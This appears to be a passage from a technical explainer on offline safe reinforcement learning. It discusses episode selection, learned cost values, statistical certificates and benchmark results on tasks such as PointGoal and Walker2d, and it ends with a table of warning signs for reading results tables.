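An agent that imitates every step chooses the safe action 76% of the time, so it takes ten safe steps in a row only 6% of the time. Giving safe actions 20 times as much weight raises the 76% to 98.4%, but the agent will still almost never complete 1,000 steps without a violation, because weighting single steps breaks up the long sequences of actions that safety depends on. If the agent instead imitates only the entirely safe episodes, it never learns the unsafe action.

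This example illustrates the mechanism better than it explains the benchmark results, because at 98.4% the agent would average about 16 unsafe steps per episode, which is within a budget of 25. Tuning also affects the results. In a separate test, weighting steps more sharply lowered the cost on PointGoal1 to 16.4, but no tested setting met the budget on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2.

The learned value sometimes beat exact values in the weighted approach. On HalfCheetah, with a cost budget of 20, it had a cost of 0, while the two oracles, which used exact versions of the true cost, had costs of 235 and 297. But its return was only 544, compared with over 2,700 for both oracles, so much of its safety may have come from doing less. The Walker2d result is more convincing because the returns were similar. The learned value had a return of 2,724 and a cost of 7, while the oracles had costs of 24 and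 50. Haroon and Fleming suggest that the learned value helps by spreading the effect of a violation to nearby states, much as AutoCost's extra cost does.

The method's certificate applies to the selected episodes. A statistical test on 200 labelled episodes checks whether at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, with at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that exceeds that limit. If the test fails, the method reports that it has no certificate and uses a cautious selection instead. It certified its selection on 4 of 15 tasks, and its policies met the budget on 12 of the 15.

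Better selection also brought CDT, a stronger learner, within budget. CDT trains on the true cost of every step, but it exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. After retraining on certified selections, it met the budget in all 36 runs across the four certified tasks.

A certificate for the data doesn't guarantee a safe policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy that imitated them had a safety cost of 58.9, well above the budget of 20.

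### What each failure looks like in a results table

| Sign in the table | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost with a return near zero, or no column for task completion | The agent avoids danger by doing little | Report completion and progress |
| A baseline that does much worse than the same algorithm elsewhere | The settings don't match, or a run failed | Retrain it with the tested method's settings and inspect each run |
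| A return far above that of an agent trained on reward alone | The return includes a bonus | Evaluate with the original reward |
| A gain in one setting only, or one no larger than the spread between repeated runs | The effect is fragile | Add seeds and report every setting |
| Equal results with a constant or shuffled signal, or no such control | The signal may not carry the claimed information | Add the control and test the signal on recorded episodes |
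| Lower cost and lower return than the oracle at the same stated budget | The effective budget is stricter | Train the oracle at the tested method's true cost |
| An oracle over its own budget, or one that another learner with the true cost beats | The oracle is weak | Try an earlier-warning cost, a second learner or whole-episode selection |
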